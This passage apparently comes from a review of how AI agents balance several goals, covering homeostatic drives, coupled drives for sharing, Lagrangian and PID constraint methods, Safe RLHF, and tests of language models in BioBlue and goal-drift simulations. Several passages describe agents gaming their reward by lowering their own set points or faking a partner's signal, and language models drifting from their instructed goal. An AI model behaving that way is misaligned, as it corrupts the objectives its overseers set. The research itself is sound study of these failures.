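An agent that adds all its needs into one drive has a hard learning problem, because the best action depends on the combination of deficits. Muraven's idea of a separate agent for each goal would divide up this problem. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) tested such a design in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*. They compared agents made of several modules, each learning to satisfy one need, with a unified agent that learned from a single overall measure of success. Both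 used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate future reward, and both had to keep a set of bodily variables stable in various simulated environments.

The modules share one body, so the agent needs a way to choose a single action. The usual method is to add up the modules' estimates for each action, as *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes for modular learning in general. Suppose the food module estimates 5 for going east and 1 for going west, while the water module estimates 0 and 3. East scores 5 and west 4, so the agent goes east. If growing thirst doubles the water module's estimates, west scores 7 and the agent goes west instead.

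The modular agents satisfied their needs better overall. They adapted better when the environment changed and coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew. They also explored on their own, whereas designers usually have to make a learning agent try random actions. A likely reason is that whenever one module takes the lead, the agent reaches situations the other modules would not have chosen, and those modules learn from them. This could help with goals that an agent neglects after a slow start.

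Dulberg and colleagues attribute the better results partly to this exploration and partly to more efficient representation. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, if each of five needs can have ten levels, a unified learner has to represent 100,000 combinations, while each of five modules that track one need has to represent only ten levels. The drawback is that a module may value an action as if it could also choose all the later ones. The multiple-goal pursuit model has the same fault in how it calculates expectancy.

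These experiments are the best support so far for Muraven's suggestion, though they cover only part of it. His agent selects one goal and suppresses the rest, while the simulated agents add up estimates for all their needs, so every need influences every step. The simulated needs were also bodily variables with known set points, unlike competence or friendship.

### When one agent's drive depends on another's

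A drive can also include someone else's state. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and the longer *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man asked what would make a self-regulating agent share food. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which will pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none.

In the simplest version, one agent has food and its partner has none. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and only food brings it back up. The first agent can eat or pass the food across. The episode ends when either agent has been low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions with 20 runs each. The first agent was concerned only with its own energy, or could also see its partner's energy, or had its partner's drive added to its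 own, or both. The added drive counted half:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Without the coupled drive, letting the agent see its partner's energy made no difference, and episodes stayed short. With the coupled drive, the agent passed food often and episodes became long. If it could also see the partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner was low, instead of all the time to be safe.

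Seeing its partner's state was not enough to make the first agent help, because eating was always the best action for its own drive. When the agent also gives its partner's drive a fixed weight, whether it helps depends on how much each of them needs food. In a second environment, the drive was the square of the energy deficit and each portion of food restored 0.1. If the first agent is short by 0.2 and its partner by 0.6, eating lowers the combined drive by 0.03 and passing the food lowers it by 0.055. Ignoring the walk between food and partner, the agent should give food away whenever its partner's deficit is more than about twice its own.

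That environment was a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. In a third environment, both agents moved freely across a field, and accidents sometimes left one unable to move until the other brought food. Coupling led to sharing in both. Yoshida and Man tested only a weight of 0.5, so the experiments do not show how low a weight would still produce sharing, or how high a weight would lead an agent to starve itself.

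Real agents cannot read each other's energy levels directly, so in a further experiment each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy. The first agent learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals.

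| What the first agent had | Decoder trained | Decoder untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Coupled drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled drive and partner's expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled drive and partner's decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that loses 0.003 units of energy per step takes 333 steps to fall from its set point to the lower limit of −1. The pairs with uncoupled agents therefore lasted about as long as an unfed partner takes to starve. Surprisingly, the coupled agents in the right-hand column helped somewhat even though their decoders were random. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation. One possibility is that almost any signal that varies with the partner's hunger gives the agent some reason to bring food.

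The method assumes that both agents express hunger in the same way, as these agents were designed to do. A robot could not learn what a person's face means by studying its own. The partner's expression also always reflected its real energy. If the first agent could have changed that expression without feeding the partner, doing so would have reduced the first agent's drive just as much as feeding.

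### Squared deviations and eight test environments

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, wants AI agents in general to have objectives with set points, partly because he thinks bounded goals are safer. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he proposes a reward that subtracts a squared penalty for each objective:

reward = −[w₁ × (target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂ × (target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

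With the weights w at 1 and deficits of 3 in food and 4 in water, the reward is −25. One unit of food raises the reward by 5, and one unit of water raises it by 7. Because deviations are squared, one deviation of 4 is penalized as much as sixteen deviations of 1, so the agent gains most by reducing the largest deviation. Unlike straight-line distance, the formula keeps the objectives separate, so the first unit of food raises the reward by 5 however thirsty the agent is.

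This agent receives a penalty for its deviations at every step, while Keramati and Gutkin's agent receives a reward when its drive falls. Their proof shows that both rewards favour the same behaviour if the drive is the same sum of squares and the proof's conditions hold.

Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for objectives that have no natural set point, such as earning money, so that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. This would give an agent a reason to collect both gold and silver coins instead of only one kind. If the value of each pile were the square root of its number of coins, 100 gold coins would be worth 10, but 50 gold and 50 silver would be worth 14.1 together.

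*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests whether learning agents can handle objectives like these, using eight main environments on a five-by-five grid. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. Each combination had 100 separate trials of about a million training steps, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps with new layouts. The table compares the best of the nine combinations with an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules.

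| Environment | Task | Random | Best trained agent | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Tiles | Eat and avoid harmful squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.89 |
| Predators | Eat and avoid wandering predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | 18.19 |
| Food Homeostasis | Eat neither too little nor too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food Sustainability | Eat slowly enough for food to regrow | 9.04 | 4.67 | 0.64 |
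| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | Also collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | 16.73 |
| The same, with gold and silver | Also collect both metals | −176.47 | −173.47 | 16.82 |
| Food Sharing | Take turns with another agent at one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 41.50 |

The trained agents did almost as well as possible when more food was always better, but no better than chance when too much food counted against them. The handwritten rules show that the tasks with upper limits were solvable. In the sustainability test, the random agent scored highest because it was slow to find food, which gave the supply time to spread. Using the same layout for training and testing raised the best score on Food Homeostasis to −72.91, which is still very poor. Pihlakas also gave a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, one trial in each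 environment.

PPO, one of the algorithms that failed here, learned to regulate energy in the experiments by Yoshida and Man, who rewarded each fall in the drive and gave their agents a memory of earlier steps. The failures therefore don't show that reinforcement learning can't respect a set point. Pihlakas's environments penalise an agent while a variable is outside its range, which may give less guidance on which way to go. Average scores also can't show whether an agent ate too much or too little, and they can hide rare failures. In some of the DQN experiments, Pihlakas saw agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. Designers can't rely on a standard algorithm to learn to stop at an upper limit just because the limit is written into the score.

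### Bodily needs and adopted goals

The unwritten part of an essay can look like another deficit, with a target length of 2,000 words as the set point. Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that people's financial targets work this way. Keramati and Gutkin are more cautious and limit their theory to rewards with a regulatory system in the body. They call extending it to social rewards or novelty a key challenge.

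One difference is where the set point comes from. Evolution has largely fixed a person's best body temperature, and a robot's battery has a capacity, but a person chooses a target length for an essay and can change it. Under drive reduction, an agent that could lower its set point would earn a reward for doing so, because the drive would fall. A designer could prevent this by using the new set point to calculate the drive both before and after each step, so that changing the set point earns nothing. But then raising the set point carries no penalty, and it creates a new gap that the agent is rewarded for closing. It is safer for someone other than the agent to control the set points.

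Bodily set points can move too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, in which a person needs more and more of a drug to feel normal. Some apparent shifts may happen without any change in the set point. Yoshida and colleagues describe fever, where a rise in temperature helps the body fight an infection. An agent with a fixed set point could learn to accept the higher temperature because it shortens the illness and so reduces the total deviation from the set point over time.

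Partial progress is also worth more for bodily needs than for most projects. An agent that is 90% charged is nearly as well off as one that is full, so it makes sense for the last unit to bring little reward when other needs are pressing. With a food deficit of 1 and a water deficit of 4, the last unit of food brings a reward of only 0.12. But an essay without its conclusion, or a parcel left a street away from its address, may be worth almost nothing. A designer who treats such a goal as a drive should add a reward for finishing.

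The drive formula also has no term for deadlines. Time matters to a hungry agent because its energy keeps falling, and the agent can learn how long it has. But after an essay's deadline passes, the missing words still count as a deficit even though writing them no longer helps. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) treats time pressure as another deficit and adds it to low energy in a single motivational signal, which suppresses wasteful behaviour as it rises. This sum cannot distinguish an agent that is late from one that is low on energy, and those problems may call for opposite actions, such as hurrying and recharging.

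The drive does not include expectancy, but the agent partly accounts for it. A learner acts on the reward it expects, which already reflects how often an action has worked. In the first example, if water turned up only half the time, a trip for water would be worth 0.38 on average, less than the 0.53 for food, and a learner that had learned these values would eat first. The learner has to discover the odds by experience, whereas the multiple-goal pursuit model recalculates the chance of success whenever time advances.

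Agents built only from drives differ most clearly from people when a need becomes impossible to meet. Under squared penalties, a hopeless objective stays furthest from its target and can take up all the agent's attention, leaving none for objectives it could still achieve. Pihlakas thinks such objectives need triage, but his formula has no term for it. People can give up such goals, a process called goal disengagement. A purely drive-based agent would need a separate rule for deciding when to stop trying.

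## Objective weights adjusted by feedback in machine learning

In drive theory, an agent's priorities shift while its weights stay fixed, but other engineers use methods that change the weights. These methods come from optimisation and control engineering and draw little on psychology, though some work much like the feedback loops psychologists describe in people.

### Agents that take their weights as an input

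A robot trained with fixed objective weights needs retraining when those weights change. In 2005, Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli studied how to avoid retraining from scratch. Their agent stored every policy it learned. When the weights changed, it started training from the stored policy that scored best under the new ones.

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) replaced the collection of policies with one neural network. The network receives the current objective weights and an image of the surroundings. The agent uses a weighted sum of estimated rewards to choose its actions, as Liu and colleagues' frozen controller does.

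Such a network can forget how to act on weights it hasn't used for a while. Abels and colleagues therefore train it on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from earlier ones. They also keep a second set of past episodes with varied outcomes, because recent episodes mostly suit recent weights.

They tested the method on a simulated cart that digs two kinds of ore from five mines, sells them at its base and uses fuel on the way. The weights act as prices, and the best behaviour changes with them. For example, if fuel is expensive enough, the cart should stay at the base. The table shows the average regret over the last 250,000 steps. Regret is how far an episode fell short of the best possible result. All three agents had the second store.

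| Agent | Prices jump every 50,000 steps | Prices drift continually |
|---|---|---|
| One network that receives the weights | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| A separate network for each useful policy | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network that doesn't receive the weights | 0.207 | 0.319 |

Separate networks worked well when each had time to learn, but failed when prices kept changing. Abels and colleagues also tried learning the best value for each objective alone and adding up the results. This did badly unless one objective outweighed all the others, because the separate estimates didn't capture the trade-offs. Modular agents that add up their modules' estimates could fail for the same reason.

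Researchers now apply the approach to robots with many joints. *PCHC* (2026) trains a single humanoid robot controller that takes objective weights as an input. But an agent can receive weights and still ignore them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on versions of Tetris, Snake and an online battle game. It gave each agent 30 sets of weights and used a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, to check whether the agent earned more reward on an objective when its weight was higher.

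In Tetris, the correlations between each of the three objectives' weights and the reward earned from that objective were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the weight on towers made almost no difference (0.06). In Snake, a higher weight on the "corpse" objective led to less of that reward (−0.66). A standard performance measure did not reveal this problem, since the Snake agent scored 1.97 and an agent that ignored the weights scored 1.99. Anyone who plans to steer an agent through its objective weights therefore has to test each objective separately.

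When the weights do work, changing them can change the agent's behaviour at once. In one game of Tetris, after 500 steps, de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotating pieces. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, without retraining.

### Weights that the agent sets for itself

In those experiments, someone outside the agent chose the weights. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second network to choose them. As in Liu and colleagues' game, engineers first train a controller that can act on any weights and then freeze it. The second network sets the weights based on the robot's current state and the previous weights, so the robot can change its priorities while it carries a stack of loose objects.

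Rapid switching could make the robot unstable. The second network therefore changes the weights less often than the controller acts, and its training includes a penalty for abrupt changes:

penalty = s × (sum of the squared changes in the weights)

The factor s varies between 0.02 and 0.5. It is high when the robot is steady and low when its commands or posture change rapidly. If two weights of 0.5 became 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty would be 0.09 at s = 0.5 and 0.0036 at s = 0.02. Goal shielding in people involves a similar trade-off between stability and flexibility, but here the engineers decide when to favor each.

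*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies the idea to teams of agents. A fixed set of weights defines what the team should achieve, while each agent learns its own weights to guide its contribution. In the best-performing version, the agents' weights also change with the situation. The fixed team weights resemble importance in the multiple-goal pursuit model, and the agents' changing weights resemble priority.

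People's wishes can change during a task too. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes adapting to these changes as an open problem for an AI manager that assigns work to people and other agents. It suggests that the manager could infer new weights from a few corrections, but says researchers have not yet explored this in such teams.

### A price for exceeding a limit

It is often easier to state a limit than a weight. A warehouse manager may not know how many parcels a close pass is worth, but may be able to say that a robot should make no more than 10 close passes a day. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping some cost within a limit. The usual method trains the agent on

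reward − λ × cost

and adjusts λ (lambda), the Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (cost − limit))

Here η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and can fall once the cost is below it.

This is a negative feedback loop. The measured cost is the input, the limit is the reference value, and λ is the output that counteracts the discrepancy. Unlike most homeostatic set points, the limit works in only one direction, because λ never becomes negative and so never rewards the robot for making more close passes.

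Suppose the robot starts at 14 close passes a day with λ at 0, η is 0.1, and each round of training changes the number of passes by 5 × (1 − λ). When λ is below 1, the robot gains more than it loses by hurrying, so it takes more risks. When λ is above 1, it becomes more careful. After the first round, λ rises by 0.1 × 4 to 0.4, but the number of passes still increases to 17. The next excess is 7, so λ rises to 1.1, and the number of passes starts to fall. The last two columns of the table show a modified rule.

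| Round | Close passes, plain rule | λ, plain rule | Close passes, modified rule | λ, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 0.40 | 14.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 1.10 | 15.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 1.75 | 13.0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 2.03 | 10.5 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.79 | 9.0 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 1.16 | 8.8 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 9.3 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.93 |

Under the plain rule, λ keeps rising as long as the robot exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the robot gets back to the limit. At that peak, λ is twice the value that would hold the robot steady, and the robot becomes far more cautious than the manager asked. λ then falls almost to 0, and by round 10 the robot is making 15 close passes again.

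### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The plain rule adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts of the widely used PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

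λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are 0, the update is the same as the plain rule. The modified rule in the table has K_P and K_I at 0.1 and K_D at 0.

The proportional term is largest when the excess is largest, so λ responds sooner. The term shrinks as the robot approaches the limit and becomes negative below it, so λ begins to fall in round 4, while the robot is still slightly above the limit. Over the eight rounds, the excesses add up to 12.5 passes instead of 20.25. The derivative term responds to a rising cost and can slow the rise before the cost reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages improvement.

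The integral term is still necessary. With the proportional term alone, λ could stay at 1 only if the excess stayed at 10, and the robot would settle at 20 close passes a day. A heater whose output depends only on the current error settles slightly below its set temperature for the same reason.

Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots, from a point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, move towards goals among hazards. With the plain rule, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Updating λ faster removed the swings but reduced the reward, because λ jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced violations and kept rewards high across a wide range of settings in all four environments they examined closely. In one difficult environment, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

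*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the PID and plain methods on its tasks, even after a lot of tuning. In one task, where a simulated car drove to a goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 without it, and 0.2 with a different kind of method. The benefit of damping probably depends on how badly the plain rule oscillates on a given task.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes that methods based on multipliers or penalties often enforce limits weakly or oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced oscillation in simulations but has not yet been tested on real robots. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate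 multiplier for each situation, so that a robot can be careful near people and quick in an empty aisle. A network that learns many multipliers tends to oscillate more than a single multiplier, so the method adds a further penalty to steady it.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward. A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For instance, a model that refuses every question is harmless but unhelpful.

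In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe. From these judgements, one model learned a reward for helpfulness and another learned a cost for harm, which was positive for unsafe answers. Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, using a multiplier on the cost that rose and fell during training.

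After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the model as more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new training data. From the second round, the data included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the multiplier itself. GPT-4 judged the answers. The lowest and highest weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the moving weight. Dai and colleagues think the moving weight avoids overdoing either objective because it becomes smaller once the model is safe enough. An untested fixed weight, such as 1.5, might have done as well.

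A limit on the average harm score also permits some harmful answers. If nine answers score −1 and the tenth scores 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence test to training.

Researchers have since developed the method further. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can't oscillate. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) has no limits. It adjusts the weights during training according to how fast the model is learning each objective, so it is closer to Carver and Scheier's rate loop than to a loop that responds to distance from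 the goal.

### During training or in use

In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ changes only during training. The finished model has a fixed policy and no λ, so if it gave users ten harmful answers in a row, no feedback would make harmlessness count for more in the eleventh. It can still respond differently to different questions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off between reward and cost when the model writes its answer. Choosing a trade-off then is still different from tracking what the model has done so far.

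Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts. They show why with a problem in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. It can stay in a room but must leave the corridor after one step. Each step in the corridor earns 1 point, and each step in a room earns that room's weight.

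No fixed weights produce the right behaviour. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the corridor, which leaves too little for the two rooms. If one room's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that room forever. If both weights equal 1, every way of moving around earns the same reward, so the robot gets no guidance from it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, then update them as the robot moves. With η at 0.3 and an update at every step, a room's multiplier rises by 0.1 for each step the robot spends elsewhere and falls by 0.2 for each step it spends there. The multiplier therefore tracks how much the robot has neglected the room. Once it is high enough, the robot goes to that room and stays until the multiplier has fallen. Over time, the robot spends the required third of its time in each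 room. In a larger test, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, and all 100 runs met every requirement.

This method comes closest of those here to how a person alternates between goals. The robot leaves a room because another has gone unvisited for too long, and it doesn't need goal fatigue to make it switch. However, the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so the robot may neglect a room for a while.

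The same work also describes a drawback of methods that use multipliers only in training. On some problems the policy never settles, and only the average over many rounds respects the limits, but a designer who stops training has to keep whichever policy is current. In the table of close passes, a robot trained with the plain rule would make 17 close passes a day if training stopped at round 2, and about 3 if it stopped at round 7.

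### Self-regulation as steepest descent

Bento, Da Cruz Neto and colleagues (2012), in *The self regulation problem as an inexact steepest descent method*, make the link to psychology explicit. They cite Hull on drives, Simon on satisficing and Bandura on goals, and define a discrepancy for each need as the person's aspiration minus their present satisfaction. Steepest descent is a standard way to minimise a quantity by repeatedly moving in the direction in which it falls fastest. With several discrepancies there is usually no single such direction, so the person picks the change with the highest value of

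improvement in the need that improves least − ½ × (size of the change)²

The second term represents the effort of exploring. Suppose a unit of work on an essay shrinks the essay's discrepancy by 2, and a unit of revision shrinks the exam's by 1. The best change is then 0.4 units of essay work and 0.8 of revision, which shrinks each discrepancy by 0.8. A weighted sum with weights of 0.2 for the essay and 0.8 for the exam would give the same direction, but here the calculation sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them, and they can change at every step.

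The method represents satisficing by letting the person accept any change that achieves a set share of the best value. Bento and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process converges to a point where no small change would improve every need at once. They call such a point a "local exploration trap" because further search is no longer worth the effort.

The link is exact but narrow. Bento and colleagues treat aspirations as constants, so they don't affect which direction is steepest. A student who is far from her aspiration and one who is close to it would choose the same change if their work were equally productive. Every step also has to improve all the needs, so the method can't represent someone who neglects her brother for an evening to finish an essay. It covers setting short-term goals and some revision, but not goal striving, and Bento and colleagues don't test it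 on any behaviour.

### How the methods compare with the human model

| | Multiple-goal pursuit model | Multiplier with PID terms | Steepest descent on several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present gap | Valence = importance × distance | Proportional term | No direct effect |
| Past gaps | Matter only if they increased the distance | Integral term adds them up | Not included |
| Rate of change | Affects expectancy through the expected time per unit | Derivative term | Determines the direction |
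| Chance of success | Expectancy | Not included | Not included |
| Deadline | Lowers expectancy as it approaches | Not included | Not included |

Valence most closely matches the proportional term, since both multiply the present gap by a constant. With an importance of 0.1 and a distance of 4, valence is 0.4, the same amount the proportional term contributes in the first round of the robot example. But a person in the multiple-goal pursuit model uses the result to pick one goal for the next stretch of work, while λ changes how much the objectives count relative to each other in every action.

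The integral term has no counterpart in the model's equations, but some tasks supply one. In Schmidt's scheduling experiment, new students kept joining both lines, so the length of a line reflected how long a participant had neglected it. A multiplier provides such a record when the task doesn't, as with the two rooms. The derivative term resembles the rate loop, but it compares the rate with zero instead of an expected rate of progress, and it responds only when things get worse.

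The biggest difference from human goal regulation is that the plain rule doesn't account for expectancy. Suppose that visitors fill the warehouse and the robot can't make fewer than 12 close passes a day. λ then keeps rising by 0.2 every round. If it starts at 1, it reaches 11 after 50 rounds, and the cost has gone from half of the combined weight to 92%. Parcels then count for almost nothing, even though the extra caution can't bring close passes below 12. A person would come to expect failure and eventually turn to another goal. The guarantee from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent can meet all the limits with some room to spare.

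λ also falls slowly after the visitors leave. A robot that makes 5 close passes a day lowers it by only 0.5 per round, so it needs 20 rounds to undo the rise. Control engineers call this windup and often address it by capping the accumulated value. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier when it trains a small language model to be helpful within a limit on harm. A cap stops λ from growing, but the limit that can't be met still keeps the highest weight allowed.

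A designer could also make λ fall when the estimated chance of meeting the limit is low, just as low expectancy lowers a goal's priority in the human model. That would suit a delivery target the robot can no longer reach, but it would be dangerous for a limit on close passes, because the robot would become less careful when the building was most crowded. For limits like this, the designer has to add a separate rule that makes the robot stop or call for help when it can't comply.

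## Whether language models keep several goals in balance

A trained language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so any change in its priorities during a task has to come from the text it receives, including its instructions, reports on the current state and its own earlier answers. A student gets hungrier whether or not anyone mentions it, but a language model with several goals has to work out from the text which one is furthest behind.

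### Four environments in text

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep several goals in balance over many steps. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four simple environments described entirely in words and numbers. At each step, the model read the current amounts, chose how much to eat or harvest, and received a separate reward for each objective. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per environment.

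| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes steadily, leaving enough to regrow | Neither model settled on a steady harvest, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much |
| One need | Keep one bodily variable near its set point | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent variables near their set points | Both models pushed one variable far above its set point in some runs, or neglected one |
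| Two resources | Divide 10 units per step between two resources with diminishing returns | Both models tended to collect only one, less so when the instructions recommended balance |

The failures often followed a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs close to their set points for 41 steps. It then ate more and more for the second need, which was already satisfied, and ended 227 units too high. In another run it ended 10,978 units too high. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing its harvest fairly evenly between the two resources, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first.

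Some of the listed failures are much milder. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 splits and finished with 659 units of one resource and 571 of the other. If each total were worth its square root, the two together would be worth 49.57, compared with 49.60 for an even split. By the same measure, the run that abandoned the second resource would be worth 45.2, since it ended with 1,076 and 154 units.

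Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified some of the failures by hand and present selected runs without failure rates. The paper therefore shows what the failures look like but not how common they are. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

### What the best policy would be

The scoring complicates the tests with set points, which measure whether a model stops eating when it should. Eating earns 1 point per unit. The model loses nothing while a variable is within 10 units of its set point. Outside that band, it loses 10 points for every unit of the full distance from the set point, so it loses 110 points when a level is 11 units too high. Inside the band, only eating earns points, so a model could learn from its early rewards that eating more is better.

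The incentive is weak, however. The model can only raise a level, and random changes lower it by about 1 unit per step on average. The paper gives the range of these changes as −5 to +3, but its tables contain changes from −7 to +5. Both ranges average −1 if all values are equally likely. Over 100 steps, a model eats about 100 units for a need if it finishes at the set point and about 110 if it finishes at the top of the band. The 10 extra points are less than a tenth of what it would lose in a single step above the band.

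The best policy is to replace roughly what the random changes remove and keep the level in the lower half of the band, because the model can correct a shortage but must wait for an excess to fall. If the model tops the level up to about 3 below the set point, even a drop of 7 leaves it inside the band. A run of upward changes will still sometimes push the level above the band, so a level of 12 or 15 is not necessarily a mistake.

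The reward for eating cannot explain the most extreme run, although it might draw a model towards the upper edge. At step 99 of that run, GPT-4o mini ate 325 units for a need that was already 10,657 above its set point. This earned the model 325 points but left it with a penalty of almost 110,000.

### Why the runs went wrong

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. A revised abstract of *BioBlue* emphasises self-imitation, in which the model increasingly continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of following its instructions. Models may also default to assuming that more is always better. Training may have combined rewards in a weighted sum, which is often maximised by putting everything into one objective. Long repetition might also disturb a model's internal activity in a way that resembles human boredom or fatigue, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose are cautious about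 this comparison.

The most extreme run fits self-imitation better than a general drive to maximise. From step 31, GPT-4o mini ate 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept adding five, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325. Food was unlimited, so a maximiser could have asked for a million units at once, whereas adding five each time continues a number pattern. In every published row of this run, the model also kept the other need within 10 units of its set point, so it was still doing part of the task.

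Self-imitation doesn't explain why the models managed one need but not two, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave this open. They note that the models didn't strictly need the record of earlier steps, because the current levels are enough to choose well. Removing that record would test self-imitation directly. If the runaway eating stopped, the model's own history would probably be the cause.

A full context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is a less likely cause, because the failures began long before the window filled. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course, again with no clear link to a full context window.

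### Keeping to one goal

Researchers have tested newer models mainly for goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, developed the simulation that later studies use. A model manages an investment fund and has one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while news reports and e-mails press it towards another, such as profit. Each stock serves only one of the two goals. In simplified form,

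drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure

If a model spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested both of the BioBlue models, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All four drifted under pressure, but much less when the instructions gave them a "one and only" goal. Changing goals was harder for the models. In a second test, they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

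To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the profit phase but replaced the model's own answers with random strings. The more of its own answers a model had in its context, the more it drifted. This supports self-imitation as an explanation, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

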